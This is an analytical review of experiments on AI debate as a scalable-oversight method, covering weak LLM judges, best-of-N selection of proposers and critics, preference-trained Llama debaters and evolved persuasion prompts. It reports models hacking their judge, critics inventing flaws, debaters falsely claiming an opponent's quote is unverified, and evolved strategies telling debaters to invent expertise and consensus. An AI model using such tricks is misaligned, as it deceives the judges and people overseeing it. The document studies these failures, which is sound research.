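Khan and colleagues found little benefit from debate when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. With GPT-4 in every role, debate did worse than the best ordinary way of prompting a single model on nine of ten standard benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Having GPT-4 debate before a weaker judge, Claude 2, did not help either.

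Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the same question on a larger scale in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine tasks of 128 questions each, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. In three tasks, an article was hidden from the judge. Nothing was hidden in the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, so the gap between debater and judge was in ability. The judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

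Debate beat consultancy on every task. On tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat a judge answering alone, though not a judge who could read the article. On the other tasks, debate gave a small advantage or none over a judge answering alone, even when the judge was weaker than the debaters. Stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found. Best-of-N sampling made little difference.

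The DeepMind researchers also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge then agreed with the consultant equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In the matching version of debate, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice than with consultancy, and slightly worse at accepting a right one. This is a reason to prefer debate as a training signal, but the researchers did not train any debaters. They also suspected that the judges' own training had included far more direct questions than debates.

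These results date from 2024, and more capable models have since replaced all those tested. Later work has also had trouble with tasks that have known answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which covers code, logic and mathematics, reports that machine-generated labels of correct and incorrect answers were often wrong, and that its models already scored at the ceiling on several datasets, including the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI.

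### Optimizing the proposer, the critic and the rebuttal

In 2026 the research organization Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling as a low-compute trial run for debate training. The debates had a proposer and a critic, and in some versions the proposer could reply. The key measure is proposer accuracy, the chance that the selected solution is correct. It can rise even if the judge becomes no more accurate, as long as the judge's scores favour correct solutions on average.

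The 28 questions came from three sources: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The main debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had solved each question in between 5% and 60% of its attempts. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, a much weaker open-weight model, answered "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was correct. The judge's score for a solution was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the combined probability it gave to "yes" and "no".

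For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500. Working backwards, the rank formula computes each solution's value as a weighted average, with extra weight on the critiques that leave it with the lowest scores. The same formula, with the order reversed, then gives extra weight to the solutions with the highest values. Rebuttals add another step to this calculation. Because every sample already exists, researchers can select more strongly for one player while leaving the others unchanged. Khan and colleagues could not do this because they used a placeholder in the opponent's turn.

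Without a critic, selection raised proposer accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the ARC-AGI puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. On the programming problems, going from one sample to best-of-20 also raised the proposer's win rate, because the judge preferred some incorrect programs to correct ones and selection made those programs more likely to be chosen. This is judge hacking, and a divergence of about two nats was enough to produce it.

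Adding a critic reversed this on the programming problems, where the win rate fell and accuracy rose, and had a similar effect on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on programming and ARC-AGI but lowered it on Lean. Part of the improvement could have come from the judge having more text to read or from the extra computation, so Arcadia let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programming and ARC-AGI, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

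A critic chosen by best-of-10 gave nearly the same proposer accuracy as an ordinary critic prompted to attack the solution, and the same was true of rebuttals. Self-play itself therefore accounted for little of the benefit. The result does not rule out small gains, because heavy selection puts most of the weight on a few samples, which makes the estimates noisy. At best-of-20, five of the 50 solutions carry 88% of the weight.

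A follow-up comment under Arcadia's post attributes a large part of the improvement to averaging. The "unoptimized" critic is already an average over many critiques, which removes much of the randomness in the judge's scores. Choosing the harshest critiques had little further effect, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

### False flaws and a wrong counterexample

To save money, Arcadia turned off Sonnet's private reasoning, so a critic had to begin its attack before working out where the error was. It often described a flaw, realized partway through that it was not one, and moved on to another. These false claims made the judge suspicious, even if the critic eventually found a real mistake. Khan and colleagues had let their debaters think privately first and found that this raised Elo considerably.

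The prompts made things worse by telling critics not to hedge and forbidding them to concede. One of the strongest critiques that Arcadia published attacks a program meant to find the cheapest way to buy factory machines. It lists three flaws under headings and includes a passage labelled "Concrete failing case". There, the critic works through an example, finds that the program handles it correctly, and suggests that a larger example might fail. It also miscalculates two of the four costs it lists. The program was wrong, but the critique gives readers no usable evidence of that.

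Selection did better on five of the ten programming problems, where stronger critiques more often contained a specific input that broke the program. Arcadia's example is a problem about a random walk on a tree made of N arms of length M. The task is to find the average number of steps a walker starting at the centre needs to visit every point. The incorrect solution uses the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1), guessed from a single sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tries several small cases, concludes that the formula matches each by accident, and insists that it must fail somewhere. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct.

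The strong critique brought that chance down to zero. Its counterexample is two arms of length 1, for which it gives 4 as the correct answer and 6 as the formula's result. The formula does fail here, but the correct answer is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first endpoint, one to return, and three more on average to reach the other. The winning critique was therefore right that the program was wrong, but it contained an arithmetic error that the judge's score could not reveal. A person checking the reasoning would have had to redo the sum to find it.

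### What selection leaves out of training

Arcadia regards success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for a debate method to work in training. It justifies using best-of-N to rehearse training partly by citing Gao and colleagues, who found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning follow similar curves of accuracy against win rate, though reinforcement learning moves further along them. Arcadia warns that the similarity is less clear with two players. Its experiments also used few questions, did not test how sensitive the results were to the prompts, and relied mainly on a judge that answered in a single word. On the programming problems, letting the judge reason before answering changed little, except that it improved the proposer's accuracy when there was no critic.

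For language drift, the most important difference between best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning is that best-of-N does not change the model. If a phrase sways the judge on every question, selection picks it whenever it appears, but the model becomes no more likely to write it. Reinforcement learning would reward the phrase each time and make it steadily more common, as happened with Claude 2's "at first glance" opening. Arcadia acknowledges that its method cannot detect judge hacking that spreads between questions in this way, and later training runs on competition mathematics did produce critics that hacked their judge.

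## Llama debaters and unopposed persuaders trained by preference optimization, 2024

Arnesen and colleagues trained the model itself rather than selecting among its arguments. They trained one copy of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, to win debates on hidden-passage QuALITY questions, and a second copy, a consultant, to persuade the same judge with no opponent. Because the copies shared a base model, a judge and a training method, comparing them shows fairly directly how an opponent affects a debater's language. The study also includes speeches from before and after training, so readers can check its measurements against them.

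### Learning to debate from people and GPT-4

The base model had eight billion parameters, and the version used could read up to 262,000 tokens, enough for a whole story. Before debate training, it wrote like a school debater, greeting the "esteemed judge, and fellow debaters" and numbering its points. It did not quote the story, even though the judge could not read it.

Arnesen and colleagues first used supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. The debater's examples included 564 speeches by human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues and 2,010 speeches by GPT-4-Turbo from the study by Khan and colleagues. The GPT-4-Turbo speeches came from that study's strongest debater, which chose each argument from 32 candidates. So most of the debate prose that Llama imitated had already been selected for its effect on a GPT-4-Turbo scorer. The consultant learned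 from 2,530 consultancy speeches from the same two studies.

After this stage the greetings disappeared and real quotations appeared, but the model often repeated itself. In one speech, it wrote three times that a character's internal monologue was "the strongest evidence for this conclusion", with nearly identical sentences in between. Most of the printed speeches, at every stage of training, break off in mid-sentence, apparently at a length limit. The model rarely stopped when it had no new points to make, and it filled the remaining space with repetition.

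### A judge tuned on human verdicts

An ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge was overconfident and sided with the consultant 72% of the time, when an accurate judge would have done so 50% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues therefore tuned it on 1,611 transcripts of debates and consultancies, each with a human judge's verdict and stated confidence. They took the judge's confidence from the probability it gave to each debater's name, which was better calibrated than the percentage it wrote out. A calibrated judge is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. They froze the judge after tuning, so it never learned from speeches by the trained Llama models.

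The reward was a prediction of what a person would decide, learned from speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo. If Llama's speeches drifted away from that style, the prediction could become wrong without anyone noticing. A result from before preference training hints at this problem. The judge sided with the supervised consultant only 36% of the time, and Arnesen and colleagues suspect that either weaker arguments or the unfamiliar style made the judge sceptical.

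### Branching debates

Each debate had two rounds. Both debaters wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, and then a second speech after reading both openings.

To get pairs of speeches for preference optimization, the researchers designated one side as the target and had it write two speeches on each of its turns. The opponent wrote one opening, which both versions of the first round shared. Each version then continued separately, and the target again wrote two speeches. One debate thus produced four complete transcripts and three pairs of speeches, one of openings and two of second speeches.

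The judge scored all four transcripts. Each second speech appears in only one transcript, so its reward was the judge's confidence in the target's side at the end of that transcript. Each opening appears in two, so its reward was the average of the two scores. For example, if the judge is 85% and 75% confident in the target after the first opening's transcripts, and 70% and 50% confident after the second's, the openings' rewards are 0.8 and 0.6. Because each average covers only two transcripts, some of that gap could be due to chance.

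The researchers repeated this for both sides of 1,252 questions, which produced 7,512 pairs. They trained the model on those pairs, had the new version generate another 7,512, and then trained again on the combined set, starting over from the supervised model.

### The loss function and the brake on drift

The modified loss first converts the two rewards into a target preference:

P = σ(γ·r₀ − γ·r₁)

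Here r₀ and r₁ are the rewards of the two speeches, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The constant γ, which was 7 for debaters, sets how strongly a difference in reward counts. For rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, the model should prefer the first speech with probability σ(7 × 0.2) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80.

The second quantity is the preference that the model currently has, measured against a reference model, the version before preference training:

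P_θ = σ(β·[log(π_θ(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π_θ(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))])

π_θ(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to speech y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for it. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and P_θ is 0.5. The main part of the loss is the cross-entropy between P and P_θ, which is smallest when they are equal. With β = 0.5, equality requires the difference in brackets to be 1.4/0.5 = 2.8. Since e^2.8 is about 16, the loss is lowest when the better speech has become about 16 times likelier, relative to the other, than it was under the reference model. Going further makes the loss rise again. In standard preference optimization the target is always 1, so no finite shift is enough.

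The constant β works as the brake on drift. With β = 1, the same pair of rewards would call for a shift of only about 4 times, and with β = 0.25 it would call for about 270 times. If the model could fit every pair exactly, each speech's new probability would be proportional to

π_ref(y)·e^(γ·r(y)/β)

This distribution maximizes expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. At the debaters' settings, each extra ten points of judge confidence makes a speech about four times likelier relative to the rest. If one speech won full confidence and all others won none, it could become up to e^14 (more than a million) times likelier, whereas best-of-16 can make a speech at most 16 times likelier. Real training shifts probabilities far less because it uses a limited number of pairs and, in this study, adjusted only a small add-on to the model's weight matrices.

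For a human reader, this constraint has two weaknesses. It depends only on probability, so it penalizes an odd phrase as much as a fresh, clear argument if the reference model was equally unlikely to write either. It also keeps the debater close to the supervised model, which was already prone to loops. Arnesen and colleagues report results for only one value of β, so their results don't show how a looser constraint would change the wording.

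The loss has a small additional term, with weight 0.005, meant to raise the probability of the preferred speech. The main term constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected speeches, so both could become less likely while some other kind of text became more likely. The printed formula presumably has a sign error, because it adds the preferred speech's probability to the loss, and minimizing the loss would then lower that probability.

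The researchers also trained debaters on either the logarithm or the logit of the judge's confidence; Radhakrishnan had used the logit with Claude 2. Both debaters beat the supervised model and a model trained the standard way, but narrowly lost to a debater trained on the plain confidence, winning 41% and 42% of debates against it. Plain confidence, unlike the logit, has an upper limit, so it was also a sensible choice for limiting drift.

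### Stronger debaters, and a more accurate judge

Training made the debater more persuasive. The fully trained model beat the supervised one 82.5% of the time, equivalent to about 270 Elo points. A win here means a higher average confidence over two debates with the sides swapped. This removes some of the luck, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 100 points Bowman reported for Claude 2. The consultant improved less. The judge sided with it 36% of the time before preference training and 50% afterwards (the study's discussion gives 52%).

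The test of judge accuracy used 433 questions from the HARD subset, with each debater arguing against a copy of itself. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the supervised ones. Radhakrishnan had found no strong effect of debaters' skill in 2023, so this was the first sign that training the debaters, rather than the judge, could help. Accuracy did not improve as consultants became more persuasive.

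The table shows the judge's accuracy for every version of the models. "Easier" questions are the 66% for which the supervised debater chose to defend the correct answer when it could pick its side.

| What the judge read | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultancies, scored separately and averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Two consultants side by side | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
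| A debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant comes from hearing both sides. Debate was hardly better than two consultants side by side on the easier questions, but almost four points better on the harder ones. Training improved accuracy in debates on both kinds of question.

### What training did to quotations

The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the supervised model's. The trained consultant's speeches contained 70% fewer, though the amount varied so much that the drop was barely significant. In the trained consultant's second speeches, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from the first.

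The printed consultancies, on two randomly chosen questions, look worse than that number suggests. In both, the trained consultant's second speech copies its first nearly word for word, repeating the claims as well as the quotations. Its prompt had asked for "novel material that the judge has not seen before", and the supervised consultant had added new quotations both times. But the reward did not depend on following that instruction, and repeating a speech that has already worked is safe if the judge doesn't mark it down.

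One of these speeches argues that a character called Bbulas rigged a lottery out of jealousy. It quotes the line "You've had your eye on her for some time" three times, so the judge reads it six times in all. The consultant attributes the line first to Bbulas and then to Larhgan, the woman concerned. Neither can be the speaker, because the longer version of the quotation accuses Bbulas of wanting to "break up things between Larhgan and me". The speaker is evidently Larhgan's boyfriend. The program verified the words each time, but they contradict the story the consultant used them to tell.

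The other trained consultant speech puts its two quotations in ordinary quotation marks and labels them "Quote 1" and "Quote 2". The supervised consultant had used the verification tags, and the judge had been told to trust only tagged text. If the count included only tagged text, part of the 70% fall could be a change in formatting. Either way, the trained consultant won more verdicts while giving the judge less text it had reason to trust.

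The debater's additional quotations were partly a real improvement. In one debate, the question was whether a man planned to ask his girlfriend to marry him forever or to live with him for a while. The supervised debater quoted only "Will you be provisionally mine?" The trained debater quoted more of the rehearsed proposal, including "I want to share my life with you for a while", which nearly answers the debate question.

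Some of the extra quotation was padding, however. The trained debater on the other side ended both speeches with the same passage of about 70 words, in which the man kicks an elevator door and limps back to his apartment. The passage has no bearing on his marriage plans. In the second printed debate, about how often the characters Mrs. Perkins and Darling meet, one trained debater ends its opening with two long passages and says that the first does not involve Darling at all. Counting quoted words does not distinguish this padding from the quoted proposal.

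### Stock accusations and false denials

The trained debaters also picked up phrases that contain no information about the story. In the debate about Mrs. Perkins, three of the four speeches contain the sentence "I have provided direct quotes from the story to support my argument" and the claim that the opponent's argument "lacks such evidence and is therefore incorrect". Both copies of the model use these lines. One copy uses them in an opening speech, before the opponent has argued anything, and repeats them in its second speech, which contains no quotations.

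Supervised debaters already repeated themselves and attacked arguments they had not seen, the latter probably because the prompt for the opening speech told them to criticize their opponent. The content of the repetition seems to have changed after preference optimization. The supervised model repeated plot summaries, while the preference-optimized model repeated claims about who had better evidence. Two debates are too few to establish this change, but a judge that favors evidence could well reward such claims.

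The clearest case is in the marriage debate, where the first debater twice adds "(Debater B's quote is not found in the text)" to its own opening speech, before it has seen any quotation from the other side. In its second speech it repeats the charge and gives what it calls the actual line, which it says differs from the opponent's version. The two versions are identical, and the program had verified both. The judge has instructions about unverified quotations, so a debater gains by accusing its opponent of using one. A person could see that the accusation is false by comparing the two quotations, but that takes some effort, and the opponent never points it out.

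A reader can also check the debate over whether a family is travelling for missionary work or for money, because the short story is in the public domain. In Gunn's *The Gravity Business* (1956), the family is prospecting for uranium, and one of them complains that the trip "was going to make us all filthy rich". Quoting that line would have settled the debate, but the trained debater defending the money answer instead cites the grandfather's grumble about his heirs and then his complaint about the model of their spaceship, which it presents as disappointment with a commercial purchase. Its opponent quotes the mother's remark about having more babies, but she says this only after the ship has broken down and stranded them. The published transcript is abridged, so either side may have done better in the parts left out.

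Some text copies of the study show one of these debaters repeating "It's not big, but" many times in a row. This is probably an error from converting the printed page to text, because the same copies contain a similar loop in a prompt the researchers wrote, and none of the complete transcripts has a loop that tight. Gunn uses the phrase once. The repetition is not reliable evidence that the model's language collapsed.

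### Testing the speeches on an unseen judge

To see whether the gains carried over to another judge, Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, which they had not tuned, judge models from different stages of training. They then compared each model's win rates under GPT-4o and the training judge. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. They suggest that debaters were learning generally useful ways to argue, while consultants were learning whatever happened to convince the training judge.

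The result for debaters is encouraging, but the correlation would still be 0.98 if every improvement were half as large under the second judge. The win rates Khan and colleagues reported under each judge would show how much of the gain remained.

The consultants' correlation may be lower partly because their win rates varied less, ranging over about 14 points against 36 for debaters. Random error lowers a correlation more when there is less real variation to detect. If the amount of error were the same in both cases, the narrower range would reduce 0.98 to about 0.88, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

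A more serious problem is that GPT-4o was not tuned to be sceptical. An untuned GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, and GPT-4o may well have been similarly credulous. A judge that accepts most of what a lone speaker says cannot distinguish well between versions of that speaker, so its ratings would correlate poorly with a stricter judge's even if the consultants had learned no tricks specific to the stricter judge. Debates are less prone to this problem because agreeing with one side means rejecting the other.

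A preference among OpenAI's models for text like their own could also have raised the debaters' figure. Both judges are OpenAI models, and most of the speeches the debaters first learned from came from GPT-4-Turbo. A tuned judge from another developer would have been a stronger test.

### Whether an opponent keeps the language honest

Arnesen and colleagues argue that training against an opponent discourages tricks that work only on the judge. The usual explanation is that the opponent can rebut them. When asked in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* whether training debaters to win would teach them to lie or manipulate, Michael answered that "we have to rely on" the other debater to point this out.

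These results show little sign that rebuttal helped the judge. The judge was almost as accurate with two consultants side by side, who cannot answer each other, as with a debate. In a separate experiment, the judge was as accurate with one-round debates, which allow no replies, as with two-round debates. The printed second speeches contain plenty of apparent rebuttal, including the false claim about the quotation, but the judge evidently got little from it.

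The one-round experiment supports a different mechanism. With a single round, a debate and a pair of consultants look the same to the judge, who reads two independently written speeches in either case. The models differ only in their training, where the debater's speech was rewarded alongside an opposing speech and the consultant's was rewarded alone. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start of training. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with every version of the consultant, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the last consultant.

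An opponent can affect training even if it never replies. Its evidence might make bare assertions stand out, which would explain why debaters learned to quote more and consultants didn't. Kenton and colleagues later found a similar contrast using reinforcement learning. Training a single model on a judge's reward led to reward hacking, which debate training reduced.

Differences in the training settings may account for some of the gap, though. After a brief search, the researchers set γ to 10 for consultants and 7 for debaters, with the same β. For rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, minimizing the loss then required about a 55-fold shift in a consultant and a 16-fold shift in a debater. Because consultants trained with a weaker restraint on drift, they might have drifted further even with an opponent present.

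It is also uncertain whether better language explains the 4-point gain in accuracy. Because the quoted text nearly doubled, the judge saw more of the story, and the judge in the study by Khan and colleagues did best on quotations alone. The gain could therefore come mainly from the extra evidence. The researchers did not test debates with a constant amount of quotation, or remove the arguments from the trained debaters' speeches.

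No human judge read the trained speeches. The tuned judge stands in for human judges, and it learned about them from transcripts by other writers. A human reader might welcome the longer quotations but lose patience when a speech claims for the fourth time that the opponent has no evidence, and the judge's confidence score would not distinguish the two reactions.

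## Debate prompts evolved to persuade, 2025

Arnesen and colleagues trained their debater with preference optimization, which stores what the debater learns in its weights, so they had to compare speeches to work out what training had taught. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, instead evolved the debater's prompts and left its weights unchanged, so anyone can read the resulting strategies in English. One group of prompts came to include an instruction to open by boasting about the debater's expertise. The paper's main claim is that strategies evolved to persuade carry over to new questions better than strategies evolved to find the truth.

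### Breeding strategies in seven niches

DebateQD is a quality-diversity algorithm, an evolutionary search that keeps good solutions of several kinds instead of a single best one. Each solution is a debate strategy, a short text inserted into the debater's prompt. The same model plays every debater, so debaters differ only in their strategies.

The search starts with 35 strategies, five in each of seven niches: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. Some are sensible, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates", while others are strange, such as "You're god" in the authority niche and "Your father just died yesterday" in the emotional appeal niche. Each generation has four steps.

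1. The strategies meet in a Swiss-style tournament, as in chess, where each plays the closest-ranked opponent it has not yet faced. With 35 strategies, each plays about six matches instead of 34.
2. A match consists of four debates on a question, so that each strategy defends the right and the wrong answer, speaking first and second. The strategy to which the judge gives the higher total log-probability wins.
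3. The algorithm fits Elo ratings to the results and removes the lower half of each niche. In the inept niche it removes the upper half, which preserves a set of bad strategies as a control.
4. A language model called the mutator reads the survivors in a niche and writes replacements in the same style. Its instructions ask for prompts that are "as persuasive as possible, interesting and general".

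After 20 generations, the 15 strategies with the highest ratings go on to a final test.

The debates used hidden-passage questions from QuALITY's HARD subset, with two answers each. The debaters, the mutator and the frozen judge were all models from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight family, in sizes of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each side gave two speeches of up to 150 words. The judge answered "1" or "2" without reasoning first. Reedi and colleagues describe no check on quotations, and their debater prompt doesn't ask for quotations.

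Evolution produced stronger strategies than asking a model for the same number of new ones. The evolved strategies averaged 544 Elo and the others 412, a gap that corresponds to an expected win rate of about 68%. Reedi and colleagues describe this as beating best-of-N sampling, but they sampled strategies for their baseline, whereas Khan and colleagues used best-of-N to choose among finished arguments.

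### Persuasion and truth as rival objectives

The same kind of formula gives the expected score under both objectives:

E = 1/(1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

Under the persuasion objective, R is the rating of one strategy and D is its opponent's rating. A strategy scores by winning, whether or not the answer it defends is correct. Under the truth objective, R is the rating of a team of two strategies that argue for opposite answers, and D is the question's difficulty rating. The team scores when the judge picks the correct answer, so a persuasive defence of the wrong answer hurts the team.

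The mutator's instructions differ between the truth and persuasion conditions, although Reedi and colleagues present this as a controlled comparison in which only the objective changes. For truth, the mutator writes two prompts at a time and must make them "more truth-seeking". For persuasion, it writes one prompt of at most 200 words. The persuasion instructions also ask the mutator to explain why its prompts "achieve the most truthful answer possible", a line apparently left over from the truth version. Any difference in results could come partly from these instructions.

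### The claimed gain in generalization

The generalization gap is the judge's accuracy on the training questions minus its accuracy on an equal number of new ones. A large positive gap is a sign of overfitting, where a strategy does well on the training questions and worse on others. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with persuasion first and truth second.

| Training questions | 7B model | 32B model | 72B model |
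|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

Persuasion had the smaller gap in ten of the 12 conditions. The headline result, a difference of 13.94 points, comes from the smallest model trained on three questions. With 100 questions, the same model's advantage was 0.59 points, well within the margin of error. First author Reedi's bachelor's thesis, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, counts eight conditions as statistically significant. A rough check that treats the published confidence intervals as independent gives seven, plus two in which truth had a significantly smaller gap.

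Those intervals are also too narrow, because Reedi and colleagues computed them by resampling the 15 top strategies, which ignores chance differences between the question sets. For example, with three questions, the 72B model's persuasion strategies did 7.1 points better on new questions than on training questions, with an interval far from zero. Good generalization cannot explain a higher score on new questions, so those questions were probably easier for these strategies.

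A more basic problem is that the truth objective selects for training accuracy, one of the two numbers that make up the gap. When many teams compete on three questions, some of the best scores are lucky and will fall on new questions. The persuasion objective selects for wins and never uses the correct answers, so its training accuracy isn't inflated in this way. Its gap should therefore be close to zero even if persuasion teaches nothing about reasoning. This would also explain why the advantage is largest with the fewest questions.

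Accuracy on new questions is a better measure. Reedi and colleagues write that the persuasion objective often matched or exceeded the truth objective there, but they show this in a chart without listing the values. If it holds up, the result would be useful because the persuasion objective doesn't require correct answers. They also describe the final test as scored by win rate for persuasion and by accuracy for truth. That cannot be quite right, because strategies that all play one another have an average win rate of 50% on any set of questions, so every persuasion gap would be exactly zero.

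The researchers also found a correlation of 0.892 between a strategy's Elo rating and judge accuracy on new questions, for the 7B model with ten questions. This agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding for stronger debaters. But the calculation includes every niche, even the deliberately inept one. Incoherent strategies would lose debates and force the judge to guess, so the correlation could be high even if accuracy did not improve among the competent strategies.

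### How the strategies changed

The strategies grew longer and harder to read. In a run with the 72B model and three questions, the average strategy in the rationality niche grew from about ten words to more than 200, the limit in the mutator's instructions. The strategies' reading grade level, estimated from sentence and word length, also rose, most quickly in the first four generations. Emotional strategies changed less.

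Reedi and colleagues suggest that the strategies may have grown because longer ones contain more useful instructions, because the judge prefers the longer speeches they produce, or because language models tend towards a certain length when they rewrite text repeatedly. The second explanation is probably the weakest, since the judge never sees the strategy and the debater's prompt asks for no more than 150 words per speech. The growth may have little to do with persuasion. *PREFPO*, a study of automatic prompt optimization on ordinary tasks, found that existing methods produced prompts up to 14.7 times their original length. A comparison with the truth-evolved strategies would help settle this, but the published analysis of length covers only a persuasion run.

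Content drifts most clearly in the deception niche. The researchers print five strategies from each of several generations in this niche. The table shows their average rating and how many tell the debater to stress its expertise or qualifications.

| Generation | Average Elo | Strategies that stress expertise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 448 | 1 of 5 |
| 5 | 579 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 | 613 | 4 of 5 |
| 15 | 632 | 4 of 5 |
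| 20 | 640 | 5 of 5 |

Most of the later strategies open almost identically, with "To convincingly win this debate" followed by advice to establish unmatched expertise, list achievements and claim that experts agree. By generation 20, one strategy tells the debater to "position yourself as the undisputed authority on the topic". The shared opening combines two of the original strategies, "You overemphasize things like your qualifications" and "You falsely claim that everyone supports something".

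The mutator dropped the words "overemphasize" and "falsely", and the later strategies tell the debater to share its achievements and emphasize the consensus, as if both existed. These strategies read like ordinary advice on public speaking, but they still instruct the debater to deceive. A language model arguing about a short story has no achievements to share, so it can only follow the advice by making them up.

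The boast was also not much better at winning than a far simpler instruction. "You try to manipulate", one of the original four-word strategies, had the highest rating of the five printed for generation 10. In generation 15 it was 17 Elo points behind the best strategy, so the best would be expected to beat it only 52% of the time. Since every new strategy came from the mutator, which imitated the survivors and wrote at length, the formula could spread with only a slight advantage. The ratings are relative to the whole field, and the control strategies were getting worse, so the rise in average Elo probably exaggerates the improvement.

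Deception as a whole did well, though. In a run with the 7B model and 100 questions, rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes a similar tendency among agents that revise their own strategies while competing for bids. Competition led them to develop deceptive strategies, which then persisted. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only objective because it can encourage deception.

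### Why a boast can win

Both debaters have read the same story, so neither has special expertise about it. A judge who thought about this would ignore claims of authority. But the judge in these experiments had to answer immediately, without access to the passage or any way to tell real quotations from invented ones. Debaters faced no penalty for false claims about the story or about themselves. Khan and colleagues had the same problem with invented quotations before they rewrote their judge's instructions.

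Language-model judges also give some weight to authority even when they could check the work themselves. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added lines such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly" to incorrect solutions. Across four judges and six sets of problems, these lines raised scores in 18 of 24 cases. The effects were small. For the 14B version of Qwen2.5, the increases ranged from 0.4% to 2.2%, and for the 72B version authority lowered the score on one set. But in DebateQD, even a small shift in the judge's log-probabilities can decide a match, and the tournament repeats the selection 20 times.

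The bias may also reward exaggeration. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested models with endorsements from four levels of expertise and found a hierarchy in their influence, even on tasks with objective answers. If a judge defers more to a higher rank, a debater gains by claiming to be "undisputed" rather than just qualified. The mutator's tendency to use superlatives could have produced the same escalation, and the prompt-evolution experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Kenton and colleagues later saw authoritative language emerge in debaters trained by reinforcement learning without a mutator.

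### Whether niches prevent convergence

Niches stop one successful style from taking over the population. The best emotional strategies survive however badly they do against strategies in other niches. If all 35 strategies had competed for the same places, emotional appeals would probably have died out as soon as rational or deceptive ones pulled ahead.

Within the deception niche, however, strategies converged quickly. Each generation eliminates half of every niche and the mutator copies from the few strategies that remain, so one formula can soon dominate five places. The boundaries between niches are also weak. DebateQD gives each new strategy its parents' label and asks the mutator to stay within that niche, whereas some quality-diversity algorithms assign each new solution to a niche by measuring its behavior. The deception niche could therefore fill up with appeals to authority while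 the authority niche continued to evolve separately.

Niches might even help a verbal tic survive. In ordinary self-play, a trick that both sides use gives neither an advantage. But opponents from other niches don't boast, so a boastful strategy keeps its advantage against them.

Reedi and colleagues measured diversity by converting each strategy into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between them. Their strategies scored 0.366, against 0.296 for the baseline without evolution. Isolating the effect of niches would require a comparison with the same algorithm run without them, because the baseline had no evolution that could converge. The researchers do not report that comparison.

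### Drift that can be read in the instructions

Because the weights never changed, deleting the strategy restores the original debater. The cause of a tic is also easy to test. A researcher could remove the sentence about credentials, rerun the tournament and see how much the rating falls. With a trained model, the researcher would have to compare many speeches and guess which habits matter.

However, a debater's language can change a lot even when its weights are fixed. Best-of-N sampling can make an argument at most N times more likely, but a prompt can make it far more likely than that. A debater told that its father died yesterday may mention this in most of its speeches, though it would almost never do so without the prompt.

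*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) tested how well optimized prompts reveal the tricks they teach. A language model rewrote the prompts to earn more reward in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a model critiqued its own word puzzle for a grader and could lose reward by admitting faults, so it learned to insist that its work was correct. When an optimized prompt caused frequent cheating, it usually described the trick in plain English. Models that cheated at similar rates after reinforcement learning mentioned the trick less consistently in their reasoning. Removing the offending instructions from the prompts reduced the cheating and kept much of the legitimate improvement.

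Their caveats also apply to debate. In two of the three settings, no prompt matched the reward reached with reinforcement learning, so some of what training teaches may be hard to put into instructions. Leftover phrases sometimes triggered the cheating even after the main description was removed. And if a model already has a bad habit, describing it in the prompt would not raise the reward. A debater that calls weak evidence "clear" without being told to would keep doing so under any evolved strategy, and the strategy would not mention it.

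The instructions are also only indirect evidence about the speeches. The debater's prompt includes a fixed instruction to start the debate directly and not specify its role. This conflicts with an evolved strategy of beginning with its credentials, and a debater might follow either one. Reedi and colleagues measured word counts and reading grades for the strategies but not the speeches, so it is unknown how often their debaters boasted to the judge. They leave a closer study of the debates to future work.

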